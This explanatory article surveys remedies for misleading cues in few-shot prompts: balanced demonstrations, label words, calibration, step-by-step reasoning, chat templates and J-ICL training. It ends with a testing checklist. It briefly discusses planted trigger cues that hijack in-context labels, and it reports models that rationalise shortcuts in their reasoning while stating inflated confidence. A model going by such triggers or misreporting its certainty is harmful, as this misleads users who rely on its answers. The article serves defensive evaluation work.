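Users can't rely on a model's reasoning to reveal a misleading cue, so it is safer to write a prompt in which no cue predicts the label, and then test it. Remedies range from editing a few demonstrations to retraining the model. Most of the evidence for them concerns label biases and habits that models already had, with much less on cues learned in the prompt.

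### Changing the demonstrations

Deleting "water" removes the shortcut from the toy prompt, but a user can't delete a cue such as length. The alternative is to make the cue equally common under both labels:

```
Review: A tender, funny film with a perfect ending. water
Label: positive

Review: Two hours of speeches and not one good scene. water
Label: negative

Review: The plot is clumsy and the acting is worse.
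Label: negative

Review: Superb cast, and the story never drags.
Label: positive
```

The rule "positive if the review ends in *water*" now mislabels two of the four demonstrations. Covering every combination of the label and m yes-or-no cues takes 2^(m+1) demonstrations, which is 4 for one cue but 64 for five. With many suspected cues, it is more practical to make each one appear about equally often under each label.

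Even one counterexample should help a learner that weighs the rules by Bayes' theorem. In the earlier calculation, the fifth review had a 77% probability of being labeled "positive". Adding a hostile review that ends in "water" and is labeled "negative" lowers this to 21%, and adding a second such review lowers it to 6%.

Real models respond less reliably. Si and colleagues replaced half of their 16 demonstrations with texts on which the intended and competing features disagreed. On tasks other than sentiment, agreement with the intended feature rose from 39.5% to 52.4% for the base model davinci, which is still close to chance, and from 59.1% to 68.5% for text-davinci-002.

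Balancing the labels also helps, but the order of the demonstrations still affects the model's answers. After two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 strongly favoured "negative". Zhao and colleagues found that when the model completed factual statements, it overused the answers from the first two demonstrations by about 8 percentage points each, and those from the third and fourth by 14.3 and 16.1 points. Strictly alternating the labels does not solve this, because a model may continue the pattern. Averaging the label probabilities over several random orders spreads the advantage of the last position more evenly, but it requires running the prompt several times.

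Liu warns that a system that chooses demonstrations automatically may retrieve examples that all have the same label, and recommends adding a varied, correctly labelled demonstration at the end. In the test supporting this advice, a single "dog" example at the end restored accuracy on dogs. But a model that repeated the last label would score just as well on dogs and misclassify every cat. Until someone tests both classes, mixing the labels throughout the prompt is better supported.

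### Stating the task

A user can also say what the labels mean. Si and colleagues compared four ways of doing so, each on its own:

- They replaced "0" and "1" with words that name the feature, such as "negative" and "positive" for sentiment or "short" and "long" for length.
- They put an instruction describing the feature at the start of the prompt.
- They added a fixed explanation before each label, for example that the review ends with an exclamation mark and the answer is therefore 1.
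- They used the mixture of demonstrations described above, half of which separate the two features.

The first row of the table shows how often the answers matched the chosen feature without any help. The other rows show the change in percentage points. "Intended" means the dataset's usual task, such as entailment, and "competing" means the other feature, such as word overlap.

| Change to the prompt | davinci, intended | text-davinci-002, intended | davinci, competing | text-davinci-002, competing |
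|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Separating demonstrations | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

The two "intended" columns leave out sentiment, because both models already followed it almost every time.

Instructions changed the base model's results by only +1.6 and −2.4 points, and averages over just three sets of demonstrations per test are weak evidence of any effect. In the instruction-tuned model, an instruction increased use of the intended feature more than any other change did. For a base model, it therefore makes more sense to work on label words, explanations and better demonstrations.

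The improvements look more impressive than the final results. With each model's best remedy, davinci matched the intended feature on 53.9% of the inputs and text-davinci-002 on 71.3%. Si and colleagues did not combine the remedies, so it is unknown whether their effects add up.

A model's strong preference for one feature is especially hard to overcome. Text-davinci-002 continued to sort reviews by sentiment even when instructions, or demonstrations that separated sentiment from punctuation, indicated that it should use punctuation. On sentence pairs, label words naming the genre (government reports or fiction) raised its agreement with genre from 28.7% to 95.5%, but the best intervention for word overlap raised agreement only from 39.2% to 51.9%. With davinci, explanations based on overlap lowered agreement from 69.5% to 50.0%.

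These last examples steer the model towards a superficial feature, while most users want the opposite. They are still relevant to tasks that depend on length or layout. They also suggest that a sentence of instruction may not be enough when a model already has a strong tendency.

Meaningful label words do not prevent shortcuts either, since Tang and colleagues' triggers caused large drops despite them.

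Instructions can also explicitly warn the model against a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) examines models that extract facts about patients' lives from clinical text. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model often reported drug use without evidence when the patient drank alcohol. Its false-positive rate was 66.21% with no demonstrations, but fell to about 40.69% when the prompt warned against assuming drug use and told the model to treat each factor separately, and to 45.52% with more examples.

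If these percentages come from 145 cases, as they appear to, warnings and extra examples differed by only seven cases, too few to rank one above the other. The model also had this tendency without any demonstrations, so the result is weak evidence about cues learned from a prompt. A warning like this also requires the user to know the cue, while an instruction that names the intended feature, such as "Judge only whether the reviewer liked the film", does not.

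### Calibrating the label probabilities

If a model leans towards one label, its probabilities can be corrected after the fact. Zhao and colleagues call their method contextual calibration. It starts from the "N/A" test described earlier, which gives the label probabilities for a blank input. Write these as the vector p̂_cf ("cf" for content-free), and let p̂ be the probabilities for a real input. The corrected scores are

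$$\hat{q} = W\hat{p} + b, \qquad W = \text{diag}(\hat{p}_{\text{cf}})^{-1}, \qquad b = 0$$

This simply divides each label's probability by the probability it gets for the blank. Suppose the blank yields 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", and a review yields 0.6 and 0.4:

$$\frac{0.6}{0.7} = 0.857, \qquad \frac{0.4}{0.3} = 1.333$$

Dividing both by their sum, 2.190, gives 0.39 for "positive" and 0.61 for "negative". The answer changes to "negative" because the model gave "positive" a lower probability for the review than for a blank input. With two labels, the method is equivalent to raising the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 70%.

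Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a mask token. Calibration raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points and reduced the variation between prompts. It needs no labelled data and almost no extra computation, but it does require the label probabilities, which some services do not provide.

The method assumes that a blank input should get equal scores for all labels. That is reasonable for a balanced test set, but not for a clinic where nine in ten patients are healthy.

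### Why calibration misses a planted cue

A moved cut-off can correct a constant lean, but "water" affects only the reviews that contain it. In a simple model, the log-odds of "positive" for a review x are

$$\log \frac{p(\text{positive})}{p(\text{negative})} = s(x) + a + c\,w(x)$$

Here s(x) is the evidence from the review's sentiment, a is the constant bias, w(x) is 1 if the review ends in "water" and 0 otherwise, and c is the effect of that word. A blank input has no sentiment and doesn't end in "water", so it measures only a, and subtracting a doesn't change c.

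The table shows the probability of "positive" in an invented case. The probability is 70% for the blank, and the cue multiplies the odds of "positive" by 12.

| Review | No calibration | Calibrated with "N/A" | Calibrated with "N/A water" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, no cue | 40% | 22% | 2% |
| Hostile, with cue | 89% | 77% | 22% |
| Admiring, no cue | 85% | 71% | 17% |
| Admiring, with cue | 99% | 97% | 71% |

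Ordinary calibration still mislabels the hostile review that contains the cue. Adding "water" to the blank input corrects that error but changes the label of the admiring review without the cue to "negative". No single cut-off labels both correctly, because the model gives "positive" a higher probability for the hostile review than for the admiring one. Using the "water" blank for reviews that contain the cue and the ordinary blank for the rest would label all four correctly, but a user who knows the cue can more easily repair the demonstrations.

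Calibration can also fail to correct a bias in the labels. Liu applied it to Pythia-1B with the same label on every demonstration. Accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task and from 0% to 60% on the animal task, but stayed at 0% on a negation task. Liu considers the remaining 40% error on the animal task to be error that calibration can't remove.

That gap is measured from a perfect score. In Liu's main comparison, the same model got only 56% with balanced labels, so calibration may have done as well as balancing would have. The negation result is better evidence of a failure, because an answer that is still wrong after calibration means the model favoured the wrong label more strongly for the real input than for the blank one. If Liu scored only one class, as in the main tests, the 100% on arithmetic may also be misleading, because a correction that flipped every answer would produce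 the same score.

Placeholder text can introduce a bias of its own. *Batch Calibration* (2023) explains that putting "N/A" in both halves of a question-and-sentence pair makes the halves match, which biases the model towards "entailment". In this task, neither "N/A" nor a string of random words corrected the model's bias.

### Using the demonstrations as the blank

Jang and colleagues avoid artificial blanks by having the model classify the demonstrations themselves. For each demonstration i, they remove it from the prompt, present its text as the new input and record the label probabilities P_i. They repeat this with the words of the text in random order, which gives P_R(i). With K demonstrations D, their in-context calibration chooses

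$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{p(y \mid D, x)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\lambda P_i(y) + (1-\lambda) P_{R(i)}(y)\right]}$$

The constant λ sets the balance between the original and the shuffled text and is 0.5 in the main experiments. If every article in the prompt relates to business, the model will tend to label these articles "business". This makes the denominator for that label large, which lowers the label's score for the new article. Eight demonstrations require 16 extra runs, but only once per prompt.

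Across 27 datasets, the method raised GPT-J's average F1 score from 0.48 to 0.60 with ordinary label words, and from 0.40 to 0.49 with numbers as labels. The improvement was largest on inference, where the score rose from 0.33 to 0.49. When Jang and colleagues replaced the shuffled texts with "N/A", the averages were only 0.49 with label words and 0.38 with numbers. They also report gains for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, so the method can also help larger models.

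However, the denominator does not depend on the new input, so the correction is again the same for every review. In the toy prompt, the model would probably classify two demonstrations as positive and two as negative, so the average would be close to 50% for each label and calibration would change almost nothing. Jang and colleagues designed the method for the general subject matter of a prompt and tested it only on classification. Their results do not show that it works against a planted trigger.

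### Asking for reasoning first

Asking for step-by-step reasoning is easy, and unlike calibration, it can affect different inputs differently. In the clinical study, it lowered the Llama model's false-positive rate for drug use from 66.21% to 33.79% among patients who drank alcohol, and from 61.11% to 25.93% among those who smoked. A model could also lower this rate by reporting drug use less often overall, so a user should check how many real cases it misses.

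Yuan and colleagues conclude from Shortcut Suite, their inference benchmark, that written reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. Their figures for word overlap are more mixed. The table compares prompts with three demonstrations, with and without reasoning:

| Model | Pairs without entailment, direct answer | Pairs without entailment, with reasoning | Average of both classes, direct answer | Average of both classes, with reasoning |
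|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3.6% | 66.2% | 52% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38.7% | 75.3% | 66% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini-Pro | 92.9% | 64.5% | 94% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 84.7% | 58.6% | 85% | 73% |

Reasoning improved accuracy for the two models that did badly without it and reduced it for two that did well. Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose by 63 points on pairs without entailment but fell from 100.0% to 78.2% on pairs with entailment, so its average accuracy rose by 20 points.

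The demonstrations may explain the losses, because GPT-4 wrote the reasoning in them and the other models had to produce something similar. Without demonstrations, a request for reasoning lowered Gemini-Pro's accuracy on pairs without entailment only from 97.7% to 94.6%, and Mistral-7B's from 96.2% to 94.7%. Asking for reasoning without including worked reasoning in the examples is therefore also worth trying.

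Reasoning can lead a model to justify a shortcut as well as correct it. Gemini-Pro, for example, was asked whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails that the professor recommended them. In its analysis, it wrongly treated the second sentence as a restatement of the first, and it answered "entailment". Asking a model how sure it is offers little protection, because the models' stated confidence was generally well above their accuracy.

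These tests mostly concern habits that models learned in training. The closest evidence on cues taught by demonstrations is Chua and Evans's test, in which models sometimes followed the black squares even when they reasoned.

### Using the chat template

An instruction-tuned model normally receives text in a chat template, a fixed format whose markers show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Without the template, such a model can behave more like one that only continues text. In Liu's test with identical labels, two instruction-tuned models each lost more than 50 points when the prompts lacked the template. With the template, the loss shrank to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

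The result reversed in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which did better with identical labels than with balanced ones. Liu suspects that the template changed the probabilities in a way that interacted with the labels. Two models are too few to establish a general rule. Using the template is sensible because the developer trained the model with it, but the user still has to repeat the test in that format.

### Training the model

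Someone who can change the model's parameters has more options. MetaICL trains a model on many tasks in the few-shot format to make it better at working out a task from demonstrations. Symbol tuning is similar but uses arbitrary words as labels. But both can make a model follow misleading demonstrations more readily, as symbol tuning did with Qwen3-14B.

Li and colleagues designed J-ICL to teach a model when a demonstrated rule applies. The "J" stands for jurisdiction. Their training data contains two kinds of prompt:

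- In a valid prompt, the demonstrations follow the right rule. For example, they count how often a letter occurs in a sentence.
- In an inapplicable prompt, the demonstrations consistently follow another rule, such as the correct count plus one. The text describes this rule as, for instance, a private alternative that is not in use.

Both prompts end with the same question, and the right answer is the ordinary count in both. The data has 16,875 groups from 102 families of tasks. Each group contains one valid prompt and one to three inapplicable ones. The model learns only from the final answer, without a separate label saying whether the rule applies. The training loss combines three samples:

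$$L = (1 - a - b)\,L_{\text{valid}} + a\,L_{\text{valid + inapplicable}} + b\,L_{\text{two inapplicable}}$$

The first term preserves ordinary in-context learning. The second uses matched pairs that differ in whether the rule applies, and the third uses two misleading versions of the same question. The weights a and b change gradually during training.

Li and colleagues measured the results themselves, on FakeContext-Bench, their own benchmark of false rules, and on ICLEval, an existing test of ordinary in-context learning. Each cell gives the ICLEval accuracy followed by the Reality Rate:

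| Model | Before training | MetaICL | Symbol tuning | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.2% / 27.7% | 72.6% / 22.9% | 68.7% / 26.4% | 73.1% / 27.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.7% / 27.5% | 75.9% / 24.3% | 74.9% / 9.8% | 76.0% / 34.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.3% / 24.1% | 74.0% / 22.3% | 77.2% / 8.3% | 78.4% / 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% / 20.5% | 68.0% / 4.3% | 64.7% / 20.3% | 69.3% / 43.3% |

J-ICL had the highest ICLEval score with every model. It improved the Reality Rate of three models and left Qwen3-4B's almost unchanged. The harm from the other two methods varied by model. Symbol tuning did the most damage to the larger Qwen models, while MetaICL did the most to Llama.

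Most of the protection came from including inapplicable prompts in training rather than from sampling them in matched pairs. When Li and colleagues removed these prompts from Qwen3-8B's training, the Reality Rate was 17.3%, lower than before any training. When they kept the prompts but stopped sampling them in matched pairs, the rate was 32.7%, only 1.3 points below the full method.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the model had merely memorised phrases that mark a rule as inapplicable. When they reworded these phrases in three new ways, J-ICL still beat the untrained Qwen3-8B by 3.2 to 7.2 points. In another test, the text called the rule either private or official, but the rule applied to the question in both versions. The model gave the same answer to both 96.8% of the time.

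Even so, all four trained models gave the false answer more often than the true one. The comparison also favours J-ICL, because it directly trains the skill that FakeContext-Bench measures. Above all, nothing in the toy prompt marks the "water" rule as private or unused. Li and colleagues did not test such a cue, and training a model to question explicit false rules may not help it ignore an unstated rule.

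### Checks for a prompt about to be used

1. Read the labels in order. Every possible answer should appear, and neither the counts nor the order should suggest the next one.
2. List each demonstration's label beside its length, final punctuation, layout, source and topic. If one of these matches the labels, replace or edit demonstrations until it doesn't.
3. Name the intended feature and the permitted answers in an instruction. Use label words that fit the task, and the chat template if the model is instruction-tuned.
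4. Run the prompt with "N/A" and with random words from similar texts, in several orders of the demonstrations. If one label clearly dominates, rebalance the prompt or calibrate.
5. Take 100 inputs that the model labels correctly, add the most suspicious cue so that it points to the wrong label, and run them again. If no answer changes, the true rate of change is probably below about 3%.
6. If answers do change, repeat the test with demonstrations in which the cue does not predict the label. If the changes disappear, use those demonstrations. If they remain, the model had the habit already, so try a more explicit instruction or a request for reasoning, and score every class again.
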